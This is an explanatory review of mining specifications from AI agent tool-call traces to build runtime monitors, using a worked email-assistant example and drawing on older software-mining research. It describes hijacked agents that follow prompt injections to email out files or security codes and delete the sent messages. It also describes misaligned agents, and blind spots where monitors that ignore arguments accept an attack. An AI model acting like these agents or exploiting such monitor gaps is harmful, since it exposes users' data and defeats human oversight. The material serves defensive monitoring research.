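# Learning Specifications of Normal Behavior from AI Agent Traces to Monitor Agents

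## What does it mean to learn a specification of an agent's behavior?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing and calling tools. For an email assistant, the developer gives the model a few mailbox functions, and the model decides step by step which to use. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a security study of real email agents, lists searching messages, creating drafts, sending and deleting among those functions. "AI agent" has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes in an issue brief on agent security. Its working description is based on the use of external tools, and so is the one in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency.

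A tool call is an agent's request to an outside function, made up of a tool name and arguments. For example, a call to "send" might include a recipient, a subject and a body. A trace is the ordered record of an agent's tool calls in one run, with their arguments and results. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025), a system for detecting abnormal agent runs, describes the agent as a policy π that picks each action from the history so far, the goal G and the available tools T. This is written a_t = π(h_t, G, T), where h_t lists every earlier action and its result. *TraceAegis* collects traces at a gateway between the agent and its tools, with no access to the agent's internal states, so an operator can have good traces of what a model did without being able to inspect its reasoning.

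A specification states explicitly which traces are acceptable, for example as a rule or a state machine. People can write specifications by hand or infer them from recorded traces through specification mining, an idea from the analysis of ordinary software. A mined specification describes past behavior, and the hope is that a runtime monitor can also use it to check future behavior. A runtime monitor is a program that checks an agent's actions as they happen and can warn, block or escalate.

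*Soteria* (2026), a planning system for agents, includes a monitor that checks safety specifications as the agent runs. When the agent proposes a tool call, the monitor adds it to the trace as a tentative step without a result and evaluates every specification on the extended trace. If one fails, the monitor blocks the call and returns a reason. Otherwise the tool runs, and the monitor records the result and rechecks any specification that depends on it. At the end of the task, the monitor also checks for required events that did not happen. This procedure doesn't depend on where the specifications came from, so specifications mined from traces could replace written ones.

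A monitor has to look for both hijacked and misaligned agents. A hijacked agent follows an outsider's instructions, usually after a prompt injection. In a prompt injection, the outsider plants text in data that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent follow their instructions. A misaligned agent acts against what its users or developers intend because of its own tendencies. NIST's notice lists attacks through adversarial data separately from uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives.

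In a public competition described in NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. Wu and colleagues hijacked all 63 email applications they evaluated. Hijacked runs tend to follow a pattern, according to *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a collection of synthetic labeled traces. The agent starts normally, reads the planted text, and then makes calls that serve the attacker. These calls may fill the rest of the run, or the agent may make one or two and then return to the user's task. In other runs, the agent keeps working for a while before it acts on the planted text. A misaligned agent's trace may have no such turning point, because the agent may misbehave from the first call.

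### Five traces and two rules

Suppose an email assistant has four tools: read (open a message), contacts (look up an address), send and delete. Its operator has recorded five runs.

1. read, send
2. read, read, send
3. contacts, read, send
4. contacts, send
5. read, delete

In these traces, the assistant does ordinary office work. It answers a message, writes to someone whose address it had to look up, or deletes something. In all four traces that contain a send, a read or a contacts call comes somewhere before every send, and nothing follows a send. The trace that ends in a delete is consistent with both patterns.

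Many other rules fit the same five traces equally well. For example, no run has more than three calls, every delete comes directly after a read, and no run contains both a send and a delete. Anyone who uses email will guess that the three-call limit is an accident of the small sample, but a learning program can use only the traces. A specification that permits only those five traces also fits them perfectly, as does one that permits everything.

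The envelope of a learned model is the set of all traces that it accepts as normal. With four tools there are 84 possible traces of one to three calls (4 + 16 + 64). The two rules accept 49 of them, and the assistant has produced five of those. Some of the other 44 are welcome, such as "contacts, contacts, send". Others are less welcome, such as "delete, delete, delete", which the rules accept because they only concern sends. But an envelope has to be wider than the training data to be useful on new runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about state machines learned from agent runs, which can replay unseen runs only because they accept more than the runs they were learned from.

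Now the assistant produces "read, send, delete". This breaks the rule that nothing follows a send, so a monitor built on the two rules raises an alarm at the delete. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey of methods for finding data that departs from the expected, calls this kind of trace a collective anomaly, because each call is ordinary by itself and only the combination is unusual.

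The alarm may well be justified. One of the test attacks in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a study of prompt injection, is an instruction to email out the user's files and then delete the sent message. Human intruders also delete sent messages, and MITRE ATT&CK's *Indicator Removal* (2022), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, records that the group APT42 cleared victims' Sent folders to cover its tracks. But a user may also have asked the assistant to answer a message and then delete it, and the three tool names are the same in both cases. Security teams already face this ambiguity. Splunk's *O365 Email Send and Hard Delete Exfiltration Behavior*, a hand-written detection rule for office email, flags accounts that send a message to an outside recipient and permanently delete it within an hour. Its documentation lists people who habitually clean out their folders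 as a known source of false alarms. Splunk ships the rule switched off, and a match adds to a risk score without creating a full alert.

The next trace is "read, send", and the recipient is an attacker. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment for prompt injection, contains an attack of this kind, in which planted text tells the agent to take a security code from one email and send it to an outsider. The monitor accepts the trace because it has the same sequence of calls as the first recorded trace. The rules don't cover the recipient's address, the one detail that makes the trace harmful.

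The cause is the abstraction φ, which maps raw tool calls and results to the smaller set of symbols used for learning. If φ(s) = φ(t) for a harmless trace s and a harmful trace t, then any monitor that uses only the symbols must give both the same verdict, whatever the learning method and however many traces it learned from. A finer abstraction can separate the two. For example, the operator could split send into "send to a known address" and "send to a new address". The attack would then stand out, but so would the first message to every new customer. Splitting symbols also gives the learner fewer examples of each from the same traces.

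Liu and colleagues address the same problem in a medical setting with two checks. In their example, an agent directs patients to hospital departments, and a run counts as normal only if its calls follow the same order as in earlier runs and its content is coherent. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails the content check even if its calls are in the usual order.

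### Counting false alarms and misses

The alarm on "read, send, delete" may be false, and the monitor missed the attacker's message. Counting these outcomes over many traces gives the usual measures of a monitor's performance. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 runs, 100 of them bad, and raises an alarm on 80 of the bad runs and 45 of the benign ones.

- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: 80 of 125, or 0.64.
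- Recall is the share of bad traces that raise an alarm: 80 of 100, or 0.80.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign traces that raise an alarm: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.71. It is high only when both are high.

Precision depends on how common bad traces are in the test set, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay fixed, so precision measured on a test set that is half attacks is a poor guide to precision on a mailbox where attacks are rare. Some papers also define precision differently. Cho and colleagues define it as the fraction of invalid traces that a state machine rejects, which is closer to recall.

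Many detectors give each trace a score instead of a yes or no. AUROC is the chance that such a detector scores a random bad trace above a random benign one. If two bad traces score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the bad trace scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Detectors are easy to compare by AUROC because it doesn't require choosing an alarm threshold, but without a threshold it can't show how many alarms an operator would get in a day.

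An overall score can also hide which attacks a monitor misses. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested a simple statistical classifier that used only surface features of their traces. It caught 55.4% of attacks with an F1 of 0.647, which implies a precision of about 0.78. It caught 88.0% of the runs that the attacker took over completely, but only 8.2% of those where the agent went back to its task after one or two bad calls. These scores also depend on what counts as bad behavior. Pinjari and Saint-Germain don't count it as bad when an agent reads a planted instruction and refuses it, so an alarm on that run is a false positive.

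### Three kinds of monitor

The literature on monitoring agents often conflates three ways of deciding what should trigger an alarm. They need different inputs, and their alarms mean different things.

A monitor can learn from normal traces alone. *TraceAegis* uses past runs to learn the order in which an agent calls tools and the conditions under which each step makes sense, then flags any run that departs from either. The two email rules are also of this kind. An alarm means that the run differs from past runs. Since the method needs no examples of attacks, it can in principle catch an attack that nobody has thought of, but it may also flag a legitimate request that nobody has made before.

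A monitor can learn to distinguish good from bad behavior using labeled examples of both, and an alarm then means that the run resembles known attacks. *DriftNet* (2026), a neural network for detecting hijacked runs, learns this way and makes mistakes typical of the approach. In one test, its 14 false alarms included coding runs with routine security patches, cleanup commands and log inspection, which resemble what an intruder does after breaking in. The network gave 12 of the 14 an attack probability above 0.99, so raising the alarm threshold would have removed few of them.

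Labeling traces is also slow. Pinjari and Saint-Germain mention an earlier set of 184 failure logs that took roughly 85 hours of human work to annotate. For their own dataset, they had a language model generate 12,536 traces with a label on every step. How closely such traces resemble real ones is an open question.

Finally, people can write the rules themselves, without training traces. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes two such systems: AgentSpec, whose rules each consist of a trigger, a condition and an enforcement action, and Progent, which restricts tool calls through programmable privileges. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests rules such as "an irreversible action requires an earlier approval". In one recorded run, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, asks for confirmation and then deletes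 data. The paper's abstraction reduces these four calls to two events, an approval followed by a destructive action, and the monitor raises no alarm. In another run, the agent exports data with no approval in the log, and the monitor raises one. With hand-written rules, an alarm means that the run broke a rule somebody chose, which is easy to explain to a user, but the rules don't cover problems their writer failed to foresee.

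The three kinds differ on the email example. The monitor learned from normal traces flags "read, send, delete" simply because the sequence is new. A detector trained on labels would flag it if the labeled attacks included deletions to hide evidence, and a written rule like Splunk's would flag it because someone wrote the rule to catch this behavior. If the agent instead runs "read, send" and the email goes to an attacker, a person could stop the attack by writing the rule "ask before sending to an unknown address", provided that the monitor has access to the address. A monitor could not learn that rule from the five recorded traces, which have been reduced to tool names.

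The boundaries are not strict, because a person can read a mined rule and correct it. In *Mining Specifications* (2002), which introduced specification mining under that name, Ammons, Bodík and Larus expected programmers to do so.

### Common behavior as a stand-in for correct behavior

Learning from "normal" traces assumes that the traces are normal, which often nobody has checked. Ammons and colleagues have no labels to separate correct runs from faulty ones in their training traces, so they assume that common behavior is often correct. A program that has passed some tests presumably uses its interfaces properly most of the time, so frequent patterns are a fair guide to the correct ones.

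One example is a server program that opens a network socket and should close it when it finishes. One branch of the code returns early and leaves the socket open. If runs seldom take that branch, most traces show the correct sequence. The mining tool discards rarely used transitions, and a checker can then use the resulting specification to find the bug in the same program that supplied the traces.

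For the email assistant, the corresponding assumption is that hijacked or otherwise bad runs are rare enough in the recordings for a frequency filter to remove them. But such a filter can also remove normal behavior that is rare. "Read, delete" occurs once in the five traces, so a filter that dropped everything seen only once would cause an alarm at every deletion. The filter also keeps errors that are frequent. If the assistant has been copying a former employee on every reply for months, a miner that looked at recipients would include that in the specification.

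The assumption that common behavior is correct has some support in ordinary software, because a program that misuses an interface tends to fail visibly and somebody fixes it. But an agent that sends too much information to too many people still finishes its task, so its trace shows a successful run. The assumption is even weaker for a misaligned agent, because its bad behavior may be common.

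## How accurate were specifications mined from ordinary software?

Researchers were mining specifications from ordinary programs two decades before anyone tried it on AI agents, so most of the evidence about accuracy comes from that earlier work. Its original purpose was program verification. A verification tool can check every path through a program against a specification, but programmers seldom write specifications, so Ammons and colleagues wanted to infer them from running programs.

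### From program runs to a state machine

Their miner works in four steps.

1. A tracer records every call that a program makes to the interface under study, with arguments and return values.
2. An annotator links calls that share data. If one call returns socket number 7 and a later call uses socket 7, the later call depends on the earlier one. A human expert has to state, once per interface, which arguments can change an object and which only use it.
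3. An extractor cuts the trace into short "scenarios". It starts from a type of call that the user has picked and gathers the calls linked to it, up to a size limit. It then replaces actual values with standard names, so that a connection on socket 8 and another on socket 10 look the same.
4. A learner builds a state machine from the scenarios by merging states that have similar continuations. A final program, the corer, removes the transitions that a run is unlikely to take.

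The third step follows the data to separate calls that are mixed together in a trace, as can happen when a server handles several connections at once. Agent traces can have the same problem, for example when an email assistant works on two conversations in one run. Once the calls are separated, the learner gets many short, similar examples instead of a few long, unique ones.

No learner can do the last step perfectly. Ammons and colleagues cite a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold, which implies that even an endless supply of examples of correct behavior alone is not enough to identify an arbitrary state machine. As with the five email traces, many different machines fit the same examples. Ammons and colleagues use frequencies to choose between them, with a learning program that works well in practice but is not guaranteed to get close to the right answer.

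Ammons and colleagues tested their specification miner on programs for X11, a windowing system for Unix. One X11 rule for copying and pasting requires a program that claims ownership of the selected text to pass along the timestamp of the event that prompted the claim. When they trained the miner on all their programs at once, it failed to find this rule because several of the programs broke it. The miner relied on the assumption that common behavior is correct, which did not hold here even though the software was widely distributed.

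An expert then helped refine the specification. The miner learned a specification from one program, and a checker compared the next program's trace with it. If the trace failed, the expert decided whether the program or the specification was at fault, and the miner relearned the specification from every trace accepted so far. Of the 15 programs checked this way, four passed and 11 raised an alarm. Six alarms came from a specification that was still too narrow, three from programs that used the selection mechanism for a different but legitimate purpose, and two from real bugs, which gives a precision of 0.18. The narrow-specification alarms became rarer as the training set grew. The final state machine had six states and nine transitions and closely matched the written rule.

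The training set was too small for the corer, so the expert also chose by hand which states to keep. Ammons and colleagues later compared the expert's choices with the corer's and found differences on five of 27 states.

### How many mined rules are false?

This literature uses two error rates. One is the share of mined rules that are false, meaning that a correct program may break them, and the other is the share of alarms that are false. Suppose a miner produces ten rules for the email assistant, nine true and one false, and over a year the assistant breaks each true rule once and the false one 91 times. Then 10% of the rules and 91% of the alarms are false. Papers on mining often call the share of false rules a "false positive rate", but the share of benign traces that raise an alarm is a third rate.

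Much of the work on false rules concerns simple rules of the form "whenever call *a* happens, call *b* must follow at some point." "Lock, then unlock" is a true rule, but "check whether a list has another item, then fetch the item" is false because a program may check without fetching. Both pairs are very common, so frequency alone isn't enough to tell the true rule from the false one. One early miner ranked pairs by how consistently *b* followed *a*, but on a million lines of Java code, only 13 of its 2,808 positively ranked rules were real.

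Programmers often forget to clean up when something goes wrong, so in 2005 Weimer and Necula added a filter based on this habit. Their miner kept a pair only if *b* followed *a* on some normal path through the code and was missing on some error-handling path, and if both calls came from the same package. *Specification Mining With Few False Positives* (Le Goues and Weimer, 2009) lists the results for nine Java programs. Between 68% and 100% of each program's rules were false, though the program with 100% had only four candidate rules. Across all nine, 69 of 649 rules were real, so 89% were false.

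Le Goues and Weimer thought miners were learning from the wrong code. They compared the task to learning English grammar from a pile of school essays without separating the good from the bad. Their 2012 paper, *Measuring Code Quality to Improve Specification Mining*, describes a miner that gives more weight to code that is likely to be correct. The clues include how recently someone changed the code, how much its author has contributed to the project, whether it is a copy of other code, and how often the program is likely to run it. The miner combines these clues with the older ones in a weighted sum. Le Goues and Weimer set the weights using rules that people had already labeled true or false, so the miner needs labeled rules, though not labeled attacks.

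On 12 programs with 1.5 million lines of code, 63% of the new miner's rules were false, compared with 89% for the 2005 miner. The new miner's true rules also found more violations, 884 compared with 663. (Elsewhere the paper gives the older miner's total as 426, the figure from the 2009 study of fewer programs.) A violation is a method that breaks a true rule on some path. Le Goues and Weimer did not confirm that each violation was a bug. They listed paths by analyzing the code without running it, so some of the paths may never occur.

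A version of the miner tuned for precision produced only one false rule (3% of its rules), and its true rules exposed 355 violations. However, it found only about a third as many true rules as the 2005 miner. The false rule was that a program must commit every database transaction it begins. Programs nearly always do, but they may also cancel the transaction. Even good code gives a miner little evidence for distinguishing required behavior from very common behavior.

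The choice of training traces greatly affected how many true rules the miner found. When Le Goues and Weimer gave the unmodified 2005 miner only the best 45% or so of the traces, it still found all 86 of its true rules. It found 58 with a random selection of the same size. The best quarter of the traces yielded 65% of the true rules, a random quarter 43%, and the worst quarter 2%.

### Testing a rule by breaking it

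Someone still has to sort the true rules from the false ones. Gabel and Su automate part of this work in *Testing Mined Specifications*. Their tool takes a mined rule such as "*a* comes before *b*", alters the program so that *a* runs only after *b*, and runs the program's tests. A program that breaks a necessary rule should stop working, so if the tests still pass, the rule is probably false.

One tool tests a mined ordering rule by delaying the call that normally comes first. It delays the call as little as possible, to avoid breaking something unrelated. In one example, a program always resets a compiler test before executing it, and it crashes when the reset is delayed, which supports the rule. Another program always sets a file's "archive" attribute before its "symbolic link" attribute, but every test passes when the order is reversed, so the order was a coincidence.

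Gabel and Su applied this to 7,848 rules mined from ten Java programs, using a miner with its usual filters switched off. The tool refuted 4,303 rules, or 55%, because the altered program broke the rule and still passed its tests. It discarded another 963 as unimportant because it could not break them, for instance when one of the two calls always triggers the other. A further 1,845 experiments crashed before the second call, and the tool classed these rules as probably false too, though on weaker evidence. That left 737 rules, or 9%, as probably true. Some were subtle, such as a rule in the search library Lucene against saving changes to an index after closing it, which corrupts the index without any error message.

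Gabel and Su inspected 25 of the refuted rules by hand and agreed with the tool on all of them. But the quality of the tests limits how well the method works, and the method is slow. The whole study took two weeks of processor time.

An agent's operator could run similar experiments in a sandbox by reordering or removing tool calls and checking whether the task still succeeds. This would be a reasonable way to discard accidental patterns, such as always looking up a contact before reading a message, but a bad way to test safety rules. An agent that skips the approval step still deletes the data and completes the task, so "ask before deleting" would be an unnecessary rule by Gabel and Su's criterion. The experiment would also need a test for harm, and an operator who had a complete one would have less need to mine rules.

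### How many alarms are false?

Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues measured the second error rate in *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*. They first reported the study in 2016 and later extended it. They ran the tests of 200 open-source Java projects while a runtime monitor checked 199 rules about Java's standard libraries. Earlier researchers had written 182 of the rules by hand from the official documentation and mined the other 17 from program traces. Legunsen and colleagues then inspected a selection of the alarms and sent the apparent bugs to each project's developers, who decided whether the bugs were real.

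| | Mined rules | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules monitored | 17 | 182 |
| Rules that led to at least one bug | 3 | 11 |
| Alarms inspected | 200 | 652 |
| Alarms too hard to judge | 10 | 12 |
| Correct alarms | 4 | 110 |
| False alarms | 186 | 530 |
| Share of judged alarms that were false | 97.89% | 82.81% |

Legunsen and colleagues used the monitor to find and report 95 distinct bugs. By the time the paper was written, developers had accepted 76 of them and rejected three. Hand-written rules caught nearly all of the bugs. Of the four correct alarms from mined rules, three pointed to bugs that a hand-written rule had also caught.

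The comparison if anything favors mining, because Legunsen and colleagues dropped 206 of their 223 mined rules after a brief inspection. Some of the dropped rules were too large to understand, some covered libraries that the projects hardly used, and others imposed an order on unrelated calls. But the remaining 17 rules all came from one research group's miner, so the 97.89% figure doesn't describe mining in general.

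A rule can raise false alarms because it leaves out other safe ways to do the same thing. For example, one sensible rule, a standard example in research on mining, requires a program to check that a list has another item before fetching one. Many programs make sure the list isn't empty in some other way, such as by checking its size, and the rule doesn't allow for that. Of the 154 alarms from the hand-written version that the reviewers could judge, 150 were false. A nearly identical mined rule did about as badly, with 98% false alarms, so writing the rule by hand didn't help here.

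In another false alarm, a rule required the program to flush a data stream before reading the result. The program did flush it, but through a more general type of object that the rule didn't track. The abstraction failed here because its symbols left out the call that made the run acceptable, whereas in the case of the email sent to an attacker they left out a harmful difference.

Legunsen and colleagues also chose only projects whose tests all passed, so real bugs were scarce and most alarms were bound to be false unless the rules were very exact. When they repeated the study with the hand-written rules on 18 larger, better-maintained projects, about 86% of the alarms were false.

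Each alarm took between 4 and 54 minutes to inspect. Including the time spent preparing fixes and discussing them with developers, the main study took an estimated 1,200 hours. That may be why earlier evaluations were less thorough. Legunsen and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on mining rules for Java, of which seven gave a false-alarm rate, ranging from 0% to 73.9%. Only two papers reported confirming their bugs with the software's developers.

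### Profiles of system calls

The miners described so far look for rules that every user of an interface should follow. A security monitor only needs a model of what one program normally does, and nobody needs to be able to read that model. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, built such a monitor from system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. They borrowed the idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones.

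The method slides a short window along traces of normal runs and records which calls follow which, and at what distance. It then checks a new trace for pairs missing from the record. A trace of L calls has k(L − (k+1)/2) pairs to check, where k is the maximum distance. In an example from Forrest and colleagues, a trace of eight calls with k = 3 has 18 pairs, and changing one call produces four mismatches, or 22%.

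Forrest and colleagues' method can also be applied to the five email traces. With k = 2, a three-call trace has three pairs. For "read, send, delete", the record includes a send directly after a read, but not a delete directly after a send or a delete two places after a read. Two of the three pairs are mismatches, which is good reason to raise an alarm. The monitor would also catch "delete, delete, delete", which the two rules about sends accepted, because all three pairs are new. But the harmless "contacts, contacts, send" has one mismatch, because no recorded run looked up two contacts in a row. The trace "read, send" has none, whoever receives the email, because the method ignores arguments.

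The main test was on sendmail, a program that delivers email. A set of 112 messages, written to exercise as many of its normal functions as possible, produced over 1.5 million system calls. The resulting record had only about 1,500 entries and covered an estimated 0.00005% of all possible patterns. In a run of 10,000 calls, new patterns soon became rare. Other programs differed clearly from sendmail. With a window of six calls, roughly 5% to 32% of their sequences were abnormal when checked against sendmail's record.

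Forrest and colleagues report that the method detected several common intrusions into sendmail and into lpr, a printing program. They chose programs that run with high privileges, partly because these can do the most damage and partly because their behavior is limited and stable. They expected the method to have trouble with an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, since that intruder runs ordinary programs in ordinary ways. An attacker may also imitate a program's normal call sequences.

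The early results relied on composed messages, which are a weak test of false alarms because real users do things that no script includes. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, added traces from a live environment. Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, collected more than 71,000 traces of sendmail on a working mail server and fifteen months of print jobs at one university. They used this data to compare the simple record of sequences with three more elaborate methods, including hidden Markov models, which represent a program as moving between unobserved states. They concluded that methods simpler than hidden Markov models were probably sufficient for this problem.

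The attack on the printing program counted as detected if any one of its 1,001 print jobs contained an anomaly. This is fair for an intrusion that takes a thousand steps, but a hijacked agent may need only one bad tool call, so the detection results need some care when applied to agents.

### What carries over to agents

A trace of tool calls has the same form as a trace of library calls or system calls, so an operator can apply these methods to agents with few changes. Linking calls by the data they share should be useful for an agent that handles several tasks in one run. As with ordinary software, a minority of good traces can probably be more useful than the full set, but the operator would have to judge quality differently because an agent's trace has no author or revision history. The operator might instead prefer runs that a person has reviewed, or runs in which the agent read nothing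 from outsiders.

The rules themselves carry over less well to agents. Miners such as the one by Ammons and colleagues learn rules for using an interface correctly. Agents' tools have such rules too, such as logging in before making a query, and a monitor that checks them could catch an agent that misuses its tools by mistake. But a hijacked agent can follow all of these rules, as in the "read, send" run that emailed an attacker.

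Profiles of a single program are closer to what an agent monitor needs, but they depend on the program having limited behavior. Sendmail's code fixes which sequences of calls it can produce, and a few thousand calls were enough to show most of the common ones. An agent has no code that fixes its sequences in this way. It chooses each call in response to a request in ordinary language, so a new request can lead to a sequence that no earlier run contained. The hospital agent that Liu and colleagues describe only directs patients to departments, so its behavior is probably closer to sendmail's than a general office assistant's is.

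False alarms also do more harm in a running agent. Legunsen and colleagues checked their alarms after the tests had finished, so a false one wasted a reviewer's time but did not stop the software. A monitor that blocks tool calls interrupts somebody's work each time it is wrong. At the false alarm rate of the mined Java rules, it would do so about 46 times for every real problem.

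## How is a state machine or a Markov chain learned from agent traces?

A state machine consists of states joined by transitions, each labeled with a symbol such as a tool name. A monitor built on one tracks the current state as the agent works. It raises an alarm if the agent proposes a call that matches no transition out of that state, or if the run stops in a state where no run should end. The learning program chooses the states and transitions, which determine which runs the monitor accepts.

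### From five traces to a machine

After the abstraction has reduced each call to its tool name, the learning program arranges the traces in a prefix tree, which has one node for each distinct beginning of a recorded trace. The five email traces have ten distinct beginnings, including the empty one. The tree branches after "read" to send, delete and a second read, and after "contacts" to send and read. Five of the ten nodes represent complete traces. The tree accepts only the recorded traces, so a monitor that used it directly would raise an alarm on every trace that differs from them.

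To accept more, the program merges nodes that seem to be in the same situation. In k-tails, a method that Alan Biermann and Jerome Feldman published in 1972, two nodes merge if they have the same continuations of at most k calls. A continuation counts only if it completes a recorded trace. The unfinished nodes of the email tree have these continuations:

| Calls so far | At most one more call | At most two more calls |
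|---|---|---|
| none | none | "read, send"; "read, delete"; "contacts, send" |
| read | "send"; "delete" | "send"; "delete"; "read, send" |
| contacts | "send" | "send"; "read, send" |
| read, read | "send" | "send" |
| contacts, read | "send" | "send" |

With k = 0, nodes merge based only on whether a run may stop there, so the five unfinished nodes become one state and the five complete ones become another. The machine accepts any sequence of read and contacts calls, including an empty one, followed by one send or delete. It accepts 14 of the 84 possible traces of up to three calls. One of the 14 is a lone send, which breaks the rule that a read or contacts call comes before every send.

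With k = 1, the nodes "contacts", "read, read" and "contacts, read" merge because a send is the only single call that completes each of them. The machine now has four states. It accepts "read, read, read, send" because the merged state has a read transition back to itself. It flags "read, read, delete" because the only recorded deletion came after a single read. The only traces of up to three calls that it accepts are the five recorded ones, so every unrecorded trace it accepts has at least four calls.

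With k = 2, "contacts" becomes a separate state and only "read, read" and "contacts, read" still merge. The machine has five states and accepts exactly the five recorded traces. It flags "read, read, read, send", although an assistant that reads three messages before answering is probably behaving normally.

A larger k therefore gives a larger machine that accepts fewer sequences, which means more false alarms and fewer misses. All three machines flag "read, send, delete", but none can flag the email to an attacker, because the tool names don't include the recipient.

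The result can also depend heavily on a single trace. Suppose the operator had recorded one run of "read, read, delete". With k = 1, the nodes "read" and "read, read" would then have the same continuations, so the learner would merge them, and the machine would accept a deletion after any number of reads. If that run had been hijacked, the learner would have generalized from the attack.

### What normal traces cannot settle

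The five traces don't show which k is right. Gold's 1967 theorem describes a general form of this problem. In his setting, a language is a set of traces, and a regular language is one that some finite state machine accepts exactly. A learner receives traces from an unknown language one at a time, in any order, and guesses the language after each one. Every trace in the language eventually appears. The learner succeeds if its guesses eventually settle permanently on the right language. Gold proved that no learner can do this for every regular language from positive examples alone.

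The email assistant can illustrate the proof. Let Lₙ contain the traces with one to n reads followed by a send, so L₁ contains only "read, send" and L₂ also contains "read, read, send". Let L∞ contain every trace with one or more reads followed by a send. Suppose a learner can identify every Lₙ.

1. Show it "read, send" over and over. It must eventually guess L₁, since L₁ may be the truth.
2. Then show it the traces of L₂ until it guesses L₂, then those of L₃ until it guesses L₃, and continue in this way forever.
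3. Every trace in L∞ eventually appears, so this is a fair presentation of L∞. But the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on L∞.

Conversely, if a learner guesses L∞ early and the truth is L₃, no normal trace can correct the mistake, because every trace that fits L₃ also fits L∞. Likewise, more benign traces can't reveal that a monitor's envelope is too wide.

Learning from normal traces can still be useful despite the theorem. The theorem concerns exact identification, but a monitor may be useful with an envelope that is only roughly right. It also concerns a learner that must handle every regular language. If the operator knew that the right machine had at most ten states, there would be finitely many candidates for a fixed set of tools. A learner could then succeed by always guessing a candidate that fits the traces so far, and for which no other fitting candidate accepts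 a strict subset of its traces, though nothing would signal that it had finished. Finally, Gold's learner gets no information from how often a trace appears, but a learner can use the frequencies of traces from a working agent.

The theorem has long been part of debates about how children learn language. According to Johnson (2004), people often treat it as a precise version of the argument that children need an inborn ability because nobody tells them which sentences are wrong, but views differ on what the theorem shows.

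Negative examples remove the obstacle. If every possible trace eventually appears with a correct label, acceptable or not, the learner can go through all state machines in a fixed order and guess the first one that agrees with the labels so far. Every wrong machine earlier in the order than the right one eventually contradicts a label. In the email example, a single label on "read, read, read, send" rules out one of the two machines, k = 1 or k = 2.

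A learner can need far fewer labels if it chooses which traces to ask about. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm asks a teacher whether particular traces are acceptable and whether the current state machine is correct. If the machine is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, consider this too much to ask of someone without formal training. Their learner uses logical formulas instead of state machines and needs only labels for single traces, plus optional hints in ordinary language. It keeps every candidate formula that fits the labels so far and asks about a trace on which two of them disagree, so either answer eliminates at least one candidate.

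Roy and Huang tried the method on 36 target formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates, and the learner identified all 36 when it compared every remaining candidate. After ten initial labeled traces, it needed an average of 6.2 additional labels when it could ask about any sequence of events, and 2.5 when it could ask only about sequences that could occur in a simulated environment. However, a program that already knew the target answered the questions, the formulas used at most three basic events, and the learner knew the size of the target to within one. The operator of an office assistant has many more events to deal with and may not be sure of the right answer.

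### Adding probabilities

A state machine treats a transition seen once the same as one seen a thousand times. A Markov chain gives each transition a probability that depends only on the current state. The simplest estimate of the probability of going from state i to state j is nᵢⱼ / nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of times the recorded runs left state i and nᵢⱼ is the number of those times they went to state j.

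For the email assistant, let the state be the last call. The five traces give these counts:

| Last call | Next: read | Next: contacts | Next: send | Next: delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| read | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| contacts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the operator regards any deletion as unsafe. Let r be the probability that a run reaches a deletion when its last call was a read. The next call is a delete with probability 1/5 or another read with probability 1/5, and another read leads back to the same state. So r = 1/5 + r/5, which gives r = 1/4. After a contacts call, the probability is half that, or 1/8. At the start of a run, it is 3/5 × 1/4 + 2/5 × 1/8 = 1/5, which matches the recordings, where one run in five ended in a deletion. For a larger chain, a program solves the same kind of equations for all states together.

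A monitor can use these probabilities to warn before anything unsafe happens. If it warns whenever the chance of staying safe falls below 0.8, it will warn after every read, because the chance is then 0.75. On the five recorded runs, it would warn one call before the deletion but also raise false alarms on three of the other four runs.

The plain proportions give a probability of zero to any step that never occurred, such as a deletion directly after a contacts call in the email chain. Laplace smoothing corrects this by adding a small constant α to every count, so the estimate becomes (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + kᵢα), where kᵢ is the number of transitions considered possible from state i. With α = 1 and all four tools possible after a read or a contacts call, the chance of a deletion directly after contacts rises from zero to 1/6. The chance that the run eventually reaches a deletion rises from 1/4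 to 1/3 after a read, and from 1/8 to 1/3 after contacts. With only five traces, the choice of α affects the result about as much as the data do.

A Markov chain is accurate only if its states include everything about the past that affects what happens next. The state here is only the last call, so the chain gives "read, read, delete" a positive probability, while the k-tails machine with k = 1 flags it.

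### ProbGuard

Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, built a monitor of this kind to give earlier warnings than ordinary rules can. In their main example, a household robot turns on the stove, and a safety rule forbids it to be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard estimates the chance of a violation from the current state and intervenes before the rule is broken, while the robot can still go back.

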